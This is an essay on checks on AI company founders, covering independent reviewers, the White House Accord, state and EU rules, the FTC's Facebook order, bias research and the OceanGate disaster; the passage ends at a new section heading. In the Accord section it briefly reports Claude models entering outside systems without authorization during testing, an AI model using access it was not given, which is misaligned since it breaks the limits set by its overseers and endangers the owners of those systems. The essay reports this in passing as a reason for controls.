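Suppose a hypothetical founder mistakenly approves 20% of dangerous releases. The company adds a reviewer who can block releases but is worse at spotting danger, and misses 30%. A dangerous release now gets through only if both miss the problem. If their errors are independent, meaning the reviewer is no more likely to miss a danger when the founder has missed it, the share that gets through is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%.

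If the reviewer defers to the founder half the time, 20% of dangerous releases get through in those cases and 6% in the rest, for an average of 13%. The company loses half the benefit of the second check, although its organisation chart stays the same.

The second check also causes the company to block more safe releases. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 5% of safe releases, and their errors are independent. A safe model needs both approvals, and the chance of getting them is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the company wrongly blocks 9.75% of its safe releases.

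| Arrangement | Dangerous releases that get through | Safe releases wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Founder alone | 20% | 5% |
| Founder and independent reviewer | 6% | 9.75% |
| Founder and reviewer who defers half the time | 13% | about 7.4% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous releases are. If 10 out of 100 proposed releases are dangerous, the independent reviewer stops 1.4 more of them on average and wrongly blocks about 4.3 more safe ones. The reviewer is then worth having if releasing a dangerous model is more than about three times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous, releasing it has to be more than about 34 times as bad. A small harm might not meet that threshold, but the harm from a model that could help someone start a pandemic seems to exceed it easily, especially as the company can usually retest a blocked model and release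 it later.

In practice, the founder's and the reviewer's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both may rely on the same test results, and if the test failed to reveal a dangerous ability, both will probably miss it. In the worst case, the reviewer misses everything the founder misses, and the review adds delays without improving safety. This is a good reason to let the reviewer order new tests.

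The founder might also become careless, knowing that somebody else will check, but the effect would have to be very large to cancel out the benefit. If an independent reviewer misses 30% of dangerous releases, the founder would have to miss two thirds of them before the two together missed more than the founder used to miss alone.

### Does independence mean ignorance?

Founders can reply that the people most independent of them tend to understand the technology least. There is a lot of truth in this. Campos and colleagues accept that internal auditors may lack technical expertise. Schuett adds that nobody has yet developed methods for internal audits of the most advanced AI, and that such methods might quickly become outdated.

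An overseer who cannot follow the tests may defer to the founder, which brings the company back towards 20% in the example. Or the overseer may block anything that looks alarming. If the overseer wrongly blocked 30% of safe releases instead of 5%, the founder and overseer together would block about a third of them. The company would probably not tolerate that for long, and executives would start looking for ways around the overseer.

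Independence is worth little without competence, but that does not justify leaving the founder unchecked. The reviewer in the example knew less than the founder and still cut the number of dangerous releases by more than two thirds. Companies can also make an overseer better informed. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI, training AI governance experts in auditing, and giving both groups AI tools. A company could also give its overseer technical staff and full access to the test results, but it cannot make a founder independent without taking away the founder's stake and job.

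The founder may also object to delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that this delay could have been in the company's interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example supports checking for embarrassing errors, but it is less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a company that skips those checks will usually suffer no loss.

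Finding people who are both expert and independent is harder. Many of those who understand the most advanced models have worked at one of a few AI companies, and they may own shares in one or hope to work for another. Giving them a protected post does not guarantee their independence either. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, who work for the same company and need its staff to cooperate. He therefore sees external auditors and independent testers as an important complement to a company's own overseers.

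## The case for outside auditors and law

A company that appoints an overseer also writes the job description, pays the salary and can usually change the rules later. Some people therefore trust neither founders nor company-appointed overseers, and want outside auditors and law to check both.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued for outside oversight of AI companies in The Economist in May 2024, six months after they had voted, as OpenAI directors, to fire Sam Altman. In a passage quoted by Time, they applauded the industry's genuine efforts but predicted that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when the potential profits are so large.

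Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told a Senate subcommittee that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She said that at some companies, staff do only as much safety work as they can fit in before the launch date. Toner left the board after losing the dispute with Altman, so she is not a neutral witness, but few other outsiders have seen a company's own safeguards under that much pressure.

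Anthropic's structure in 2024 shows how a company can keep the power to change its safeguards. Its executives had picked the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Time, a supermajority of voting shareholders could also rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the design proved flawed. The precaution is sensible for an untested structure, but shareholders may well judge a safeguard flawed because they find it inconvenient.

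The public could not step in either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, knew of no way for the public to sue the directors for neglecting that purpose.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Of the six executives, all but Google's Sundar Pichai had founded or co-founded the companies they signed for. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks.

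Internal controls are the layer closest to the models. Companies should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment, and watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also make sure that models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorization during testing.

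An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Above it, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately. At the top, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone below and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is fairly close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. But Mascellino doesn't mention the auditor or the committee having the power to block a release. Without that power, a founder could receive a critical audit, promise to fix the problems and launch the model anyway.

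The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some after meeting the companies on December 3, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker promise on board oversight, saying they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

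Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract.

The Accord includes no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments, and that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". In October, though, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants the government's goodwill has some reason to take that warning seriously, but it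 cannot know in advance what penalty, if any, it would face for missing a deadline.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The Accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not settle who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An AI company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope, receive a favorable report and still keep the same promise as a company that commissioned a thorough review from reviewers with no ties to it.

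Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits, as her article discloses. Another auditor made a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut. Both would probably gain business from rules that favored established audit firms. That is a good reason to be wary of their remedies, but the gap they describe is real. Some of Desai's proposals, such as requiring auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start work, would also constrain firms like hers.

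### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of third parties to assess risks. The company must also publish a report before it deploys a new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators.

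Because of the word "any", a company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, would have required annual audits by independent third parties, but the final law does not. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judges the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risk. Disclosure makes it harder for a founder to abandon a promise quietly, since a company that changes its framework must publish and explain the change. But the founder can still write the framework and decide whether the model meets it.

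New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely tracks the California law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it too requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The more interesting difference may be the enforcer, the New York Department of Financial Services, which the act gives broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That department also supervises banks, so its staff already know the arguments for independent risk officers. It is unclear whether they will apply those arguments to AI companies.

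The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing it. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. This executive must not also be responsible for research or product development, so a co-founder who runs research could not hold the post.

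Companies that sign the code must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The code defines these evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It is unclear whether a small testing firm with one very large client would meet that definition.

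| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside review | Independence from founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 | External auditor | "Independent" board committee, but no definition |
| SB 53 | In force | Company describes any review it uses | No requirement |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | No requirement |
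| EU code | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in force | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Risk monitor cannot run research or products |

None of these rules specifically requires a company's overseers to be independent of its founders. Even under the EU code, a founder who is chief executive could choose the risk officer and then overrule the officer's advice on a release.

### The 2019 order against Facebook

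An American regulator has limited a controlling founder's say over one kind of risk. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to protect users' privacy and to have an outside assessment every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

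In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter 20-year order. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, held a majority of the shareholder votes. The FTC said the new order would remove his "unfettered control" over decisions affecting privacy.

The order did this largely by changing who could hire and fire the overseers:

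- **The privacy committee.** Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. A separate nominating committee, also independent, chose its members, and only a supermajority vote could remove them.
- **The compliance officers.** These officers ran the privacy programme. The privacy committee had to approve their appointment, and only the committee could remove them, so Zuckerberg could not.
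- **The outside assessor.** Facebook still chose and paid the assessor, but the FTC could reject or remove it. The assessor had to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on management's word, and reported to the privacy committee every quarter.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers also had to certify separately to the FTC that the company was complying. A false certification could expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties.

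These job protections for overseers are much stronger than anything in the AI rules. But Zuckerberg still had enough votes to elect the board that the committee came from, and the assessor could not veto a new product. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little to change the business model behind the violations.

The order took effect in April 2020. Three years later the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of failing to comply fully. It said the assessor had found weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about a messaging app for children and of giving some app developers more access to users' data than it had promised, although much of this conduct happened before the new order took effect. Meta called the move a political stunt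 and challenged it in court.

These accusations by a regulator don't prove that Meta broke the order. They do suggest that the new assessor was more willing than PwC to report bad news, as one would hope after the FTC tightened the rules on evidence. But the FTC evidently thought that reporting problems had not been enough to get them fixed. It proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied.

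The case shows that a regulator can keep a founder out of some oversight decisions without removing the founder from the company. But the FTC imposed the stricter order only after it believed Facebook had broken the earlier one, and then took three more years to allege further failures. Acting this late may be tolerable for privacy, but it would be a poor way to oversee a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

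### Do outsiders know enough?

Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that outsiders would struggle to examine AI models. "They're very complex," he told reporters, according to Duball. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune accepts that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies. But it argues that outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of the relevant skill, and that the industry lacks a system requiring companies to use it. Some companies do so voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, commissions external reviews of its risk reports.

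Governments could also hire more experts. Toner recommends faster federal hiring and more money for agencies that do technical work. This would help, though governments would be competing with some of the richest companies in the world for staff.

A harder problem is that even experts lack agreed methods. Toner told the senators that nobody had a scientifically grounded way to assess what risks a model poses. An auditor can still check whether a company followed its own procedures, but certifying that the model is safe is much more difficult. This is a reason to expect less from audits, but it does little to support leaving the judgement to the founder, who has no agreed method either.

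### Who pays the auditor?

If an AI company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

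AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Toner suggests a federal authority to license auditors, which could perhaps also assign them. She also sees auditors as a compromise between secrecy and full publication, because a company can show confidential material to a few vetted people.

The Gujarat system would not transfer perfectly to AI. Pollution measurements are fairly cheap to repeat, but few organisations can test the most advanced models, so there might be hardly any auditors to choose from at random. Still, the experiment suggests that auditors' conflict of interest comes largely from how companies hire and pay them, which the law can change.

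### Can the law keep up?

In *The AI power paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, warn that AI's complexity and speed will make it almost impossible for governments to write relevant rules at a reasonable pace. New York offers some support for this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and an amended version in March 2026. It will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature passed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI.

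Toner answers that companies are building more powerful systems without waiting for the science to mature, so lawmakers should not wait either. She proposes starting with reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection, which would help the government notice when it needs to do more.

A law that named a particular test for biological risk might be out of date within a year, but one that barred the head of research from also overseeing risk should last longer because it would not depend on how the models work. The Basel Committee's similar guidance for banks has lasted since 2015. It can also help that laws are slow to change, because a founder under pressure to launch can rewrite a company policy in an afternoon, but not a statute.

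## Whether committed founders judge their own risks accurately

Psychologists have spent half a century studying people who try to be accurate and still err in the direction that suits them. Even sincere founders may therefore misjudge their own companies' risks. If committed founders could judge those risks accurately, independent overseers would add little except delay.

### How sincere people go wrong

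People rarely feel dishonest when they engage in motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be reasonable. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot find one. But their search is biased, because they recall helpful facts more readily and stop looking once they have enough.

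Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed this in an experiment published in 1992. Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for a medical condition that the researchers had made up. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought a colour change would mean they were healthy waited longer for it, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who thought it would mean they were ill.

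Repeating a worrying test is sensible, but people seldom repeat a reassuring one. An AI company that re-examines only the results that would delay a launch will end up with too many reassuring results, even if it fakes nothing and conducts every re-examination fairly.

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. In a 1976 experiment, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to decide which division of a company should get research money. When that division then did badly, students who had made the original choice gave it more money than those who had inherited it. When a decision turns out badly, it reflects on the judgement of whoever made it, and giving more money lets that person put off accepting this. In *Sunk cost*, Gwern warns against confusing evidence on organisations with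 evidence on individuals, but notes that the problem seems especially common in groups and in software projects.

Both habits differ from lying. Liars know the true answer and would give it if honesty benefited them more, but people engaged in motivated reasoning would still give the wrong one. Sincerity offers little protection, because founders who examine their own motives will find nothing wrong with them.

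### Paying people to be impartial

Researchers can separate bias from dishonesty by paying people to be right. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, did this with 112 volunteers in groups of four. In every group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each advised by their own agent. All four read the same documents.

After giving their advice, the agents privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The agents apparently could not drop their partisan view even when they were rewarded for accuracy.

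The agents knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a similar experiment with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. The buyers and sellers in that experiment did no better than their agents. When asked for a private and accurate valuation, buyers averaged about $11 million and sellers about $18 million.

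How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their bias. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a higher or lower price, were about as biased as agents who took a share of the proceeds. If this holds for founders, giving away 80% of their equity would not make them impartial, because they would still be the people who built the model. But the sums were tiny and there were only nine or ten agents for each combination of role and pay, so we can't infer much from the experiment about the effect of a fortune.

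Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five ambiguous cases and judged whether the company's accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but the client was imaginary, and the auditors were alert to bias because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and because the consent form mentioned bias in its title.

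These experiments show that a role can distort a sincere person's judgement, but not how much it distorts any particular founder's. Most of the agents were in their twenties and had held their role for less than an afternoon. A founder has far more expertise and has also spent years making the case for the company to investors, recruits and journalists.

### Bad loans and new executives

Researchers can test escalation outside the laboratory by studying bank loans. A bank has to set money aside (a provision) when it expects a borrower to default, and it writes the loan off when it no longer expects repayment. An executive who approved the loan may be slow to do either.

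*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions for loan losses and write-offs, as would be expected if new executives were more willing to admit that a loan had gone bad. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the banks were apparently not just firing people over bad loans.

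The newcomers may have had different incentives. According to *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025), a sitting chief executive can protect reported profits by delaying provisions for bad loans, and may lend a failing borrower more money to keep up its payments. A new chief executive gains nothing from waiting, because the default would probably come later in their tenure and count against them. If so, the old chief executive may know that the loan is bad.

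Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* examines Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age, so their departures could not have been a reaction to bad loans. Their successors still raised provisions and reduced lending. Share prices then fell, which could mean either that investors were learning the truth about the loans or that they thought the new chief executives were harming the business.

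None of this research can show what the executives privately believed, so it is weaker evidence about sincere people than the experiments are. It does suggest that the person who made a decision is often a poor choice to judge when it has failed, whether because of pride or career concerns. A bank eventually gets a new chief executive who did not approve the old loans, but an AI company whose founder has secure control might not get a new leader for decades.

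### Are founders worse than other executives?

Founders have made more of their company's decisions than anyone else, so they should be especially prone to escalation. *Reinvestment decisions by entrepreneurs* (McCarthy, Schoorman and Cooper, 1993) tested this with survey data on 1,112 firms. Owners who had started their business were more likely to expand it than owners who had bought theirs, and very overconfident owners were also more likely to expand. This fits the theory, since a buyer has fewer past choices to defend. But people who start companies may just be more ambitious, and expansion is often the right decision.

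Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at large American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2008 to 2012, using four indirect signs of overconfidence. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and made more optimistic statements in calls with investors, and company performance did not seem to explain the difference. They were more likely to forecast earnings that turned out too high. They also held on to share options that they could have cashed in at a profit, which suggests that they thought the shares were undervalued. Investors did not appear to allow for founders' overconfidence.

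Company filings show a similar pattern. *Overconfidence in Founder-Led Firms* (Roberto, 2018) summarises a study of 11,285 annual reports, in which founder-led companies used more positive and less negative language than others.

The earnings forecasts are the most convincing of these measures because they can be checked against actual earnings, whereas a cheerful tone might be justified or might be salesmanship. But all the measures concern business prospects, and AI founders are unusual in that some warn loudly that their technology could be catastrophic. Those founders can still be overconfident about their own companies. A founder can believe that most companies would handle a dangerous model badly but that their own will handle it well, and the belief about their own company is the one that matters when they approve a release.

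### Does a good cause make people careless?

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel entitled to behave less well afterwards. It would be an argument against relying on mission-driven founders, who might feel that years of safety research entitled them to take shortcuts.

The evidence for moral licensing, the idea that feeling virtuous makes people behave less ethically afterward, is weak. In a well-known 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write about themselves. Those who used flattering words then offered an average of $1.07 to charity, while those who used unflattering words offered $5.30. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to replicate the effect three times in 2014 and didn't find it. In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was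 larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this publication bias in 2019, their estimates ranged from roughly zero to 0.18.

Even if an effect of that size were real, it would come from small good deeds followed within the hour by small lapses, which is very unlike a founder's career. Critics of founder control have better arguments and should probably not use this one.

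### OceanGate

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On June 18, 2023, Titan's carbon fibre hull collapsed more than 3,300 metres down, killing Rush and the four other people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that the disaster was preventable and describes how Rush came to control nearly every decision about whether the vessel was safe.

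Rush seems to have believed in his submersible. In January 2018 he told a critic, in a meeting he recorded, that diving in it was "one of the safest things I will ever do". That December he took it down alone to 3,939 metres. A founder who risks his own life gives much stronger evidence of his confidence than one who pledges shares, but Rush's confidence was misplaced.

The critic was David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, responsible for the safety of crew and clients. On January 18, 2018, he submitted an inspection report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He did not want the company to use the vessel, even in trials, until those components had been dealt with. At the meeting the next day, he argued for more testing of the hull. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, Rush answered that "there has to be some confidence in senior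 management" and that not everybody at Boeing gets to sign off on the aerodynamics.

OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation, and its email to alert the Coast Guard did not reach the intended recipient. Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December. Outside oversight existed in law, so the case is also a reason not to rely on law alone.

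OceanGate's safety manual called for a director of safety, but the U.S. Coast Guard could not identify anyone who had held the job. Several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. A mission director could in theory cancel a dive, but reported to Rush, who was often also the pilot. The manual required the company to cancel any dive that received three "strikes" for significant safety issues. Staff left the scoring to Rush, and investigators found no dive that OceanGate had cancelled under this rule.

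On a dive to the Titanic in July 2021, the mechanism for dropping ballast failed, and the mission director repeatedly told Rush to release the whole weight tray so that Titan could rise. Rush refused because there was no spare tray and losing it could have disrupted later expeditions. He proposed sitting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until a backup release corroded through. The crew eventually dropped some weights without losing the tray.

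### The warnings about the hull

In April 2019 an experienced submersible owner joined a test dive and heard noises like gunshots from the hull. He wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a defect that was getting worse under pressure, and later asked what result would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to gather data, but did not name a result that would make him stop.

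OceanGate's director of engineering also thought the hull was flexing too much and refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, which forced Rush to schedule more tests. A pilot then found a crack about four feet long. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate told its customers that the expedition was off because of problems with the support ship, fired the engineer in July, and eventually built a new hull.

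In July 2022, people inside OceanGate's submersible Titan heard a loud bang as it neared the surface. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, sensor data from that season's dives pointed to serious structural damage in Titan's second hull, but OceanGate either did not review the readings, misunderstood them or ignored them. One of the company's directors told a contractor who raised concerns that she did not have "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early.

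Rush kept assuring people that the hull's sensors would warn them in time. The engineer who had worked on the system at the University of Washington testified that it could help decide whether to retire a hull but was not designed to predict a sudden failure during a dive. Each safe return must have made the hull seem more trustworthy, even though the dive could have weakened it. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, also faults OceanGate's engineering process.

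By early 2023, OceanGate was asking staff to go without pay for a while, and it still had to deliver dives for which passengers had paid up to $250,000 each. Its latest director of engineering left over safety concerns, and Rush did not fill the post before the summer expedition. An earlier director of engineering had blocked a trip to the Titanic.

OceanGate's six-member board met regularly, but it hardly provided independent oversight. Rush controlled most of what it heard. One director, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, told investigators that he had no expertise in regulation or naval engineering. He could not recall a director ever objecting to anything, and said that Rush "was and always will remain to me a hero". A former director of engineering said that another board member had been responsible for hardware in the hull's monitoring system.

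### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

OceanGate's mission was to open up the deep ocean, which is not a safety mission, so Rush's failure does not directly test whether founders with a safety mission judge risk well. The largest AI companies also employ many people to work on safety and publish their test results, while OceanGate was a small firm running out of money.

Some of what went wrong at OceanGate was ordinary dishonesty. The company hid the crack from its customers and overstated Titan's tonnage so that Rush could get a captain's licence. Rush may also have deceived himself about the hull, and the evidence does not clearly distinguish his self-deception from his deception of others.

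Submersible builders had established standards and a good safety record, and more than 20 specialists backed a letter urging Rush to follow accepted practice. Critics of an AI release usually have no comparable standard to cite, so it is easier for an AI founder to disagree with them in good faith and harder to show that the founder is wrong. Titan's passengers also signed a waiver that mentioned death nine times, whereas most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm have not agreed to the risk.

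People also study OceanGate because it ended in disaster. Stubborn founders whose critics turn out to be wrong don't prompt hearings, so the case can't show how often founders misjudge their risks. It is useful because it shows how far one person's error can go uncorrected when everyone who might catch it depends on that person.

### "It is safer if we build it"

AI founders have a reason to continue that Rush lacked. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that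 it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers less focused on safety.

This belief changes how escalation works. Rush had to explain away bad news about his hull to keep diving, but an AI founder can accept bad news in full and treat it as a reason to carry on, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the more important it seems that a careful company should lead. The founder need not feel any conflict between caution and ambition.

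The belief also depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful company shuts down. Its founder thinks staying in business lowers this by 2 percentage points, through safety research and a good example, and raises it by 1 point, through its own models and the extra competition. Continuing then appears to reduce the risk to 9%. But if the founder has overestimated the benefit and underestimated the harm by one point each, the true figure is 11% and shutting down would have been safer. Errors that small would be easy to make, and the founder has a personal interest in both estimates.

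Founders are also subject to a selection effect, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten well-meaning groups consider starting an AI company when doing so would make the world less safe, and each has a 90% chance of realising this. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead, and any founder who does will have misjudged the risk, even if they are entirely sincere.

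### The best defence of the belief

A convenient belief can still be true. Several companies are building advanced AI, and some would continue if one careful rival closed. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, hire people who would otherwise work for a less careful competitor, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider. It may also influence other companies. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within about eight months.

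Critics have motives too, since a person who has spent years predicting disaster may not want to be proved wrong. It is fairer to ask what evidence would count against a belief than to speculate about why people hold it.

One such piece of evidence would be that careful companies speed up their rivals. OpenAI was partly a response to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, and both Musk and Sutskever later started AI companies of their own. Each founder had a reason to think the world needed another developer, and more developers now compete for the same customers. This doesn't prove that any one of them was wrong, but it should lower confidence in the argument. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a 2025 essay by the critic Remmelt Ellen on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case against Anthropic's founders, based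 partly on their earlier work at OpenAI.

The belief would also be weaker if a careful company behaved much like its rivals whenever caution required sacrifice. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his February 2026 resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. He gave few specifics, so outsiders can't tell how serious the lapses were, but he had worked closely on the problem and was not a competitor.

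A founder who holds the belief carefully should be able to say in advance what would change it, such as evidence that a release had shortened a rival's schedule. The submersible owner asked Rush for this kind of limit and did not get one. Even with a written limit, someone has to judge whether the company has reached it. If the founder is the judge, they can always conclude that the marginal risk (the risk the company adds to what its competitors' systems already pose) is still acceptable.

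### Hired officers have biases too

Founders may rightly reply that all of this is also true of the people who would oversee them. The professionals who favoured their client in the experiment were hired auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, and calls the process "moral seduction". A risk officer who depends on the founder for a salary will probably come to see most releases as the founder does, and sincerely believe that the evidence supports that view.

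But the bias in those experiments depended on which side people were working for, with sellers' agents erring upwards and buyers' agents erring downwards. An officer who answers to a board committee or a regulator will also have biases, perhaps including too much fear of blame, but is less likely to share the founder's, so a second check is worth having.

Companies can also change an officer's incentives. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used a commercial bank's internal reports to study its loan officers. The officers tended to hold back bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. The bank routinely reassigned them to different borrowers, and when they expected to hand over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because reporting a problem themselves was better for their careers than having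 a successor find it.

This evidence comes from one bank, where officers were judging whether borrowers would repay, which is much easier to check than catastrophic risk. But an AI company could use the same approach by limiting the person who approves its risk assessments to a term of a few years and announcing the end date in advance. A founder could serve one term like anyone else, but a founder who expects to keep the post indefinitely has no successor to worry about.

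## Whether founders' commitments survive fundraising and competition

A founder who judges a model's risks correctly may still release the model because a competitor is catching up or the company needs money. Every company faces these pressures, but they matter more if the person who feels them most also decides which risks are acceptable.

### A race between two teams

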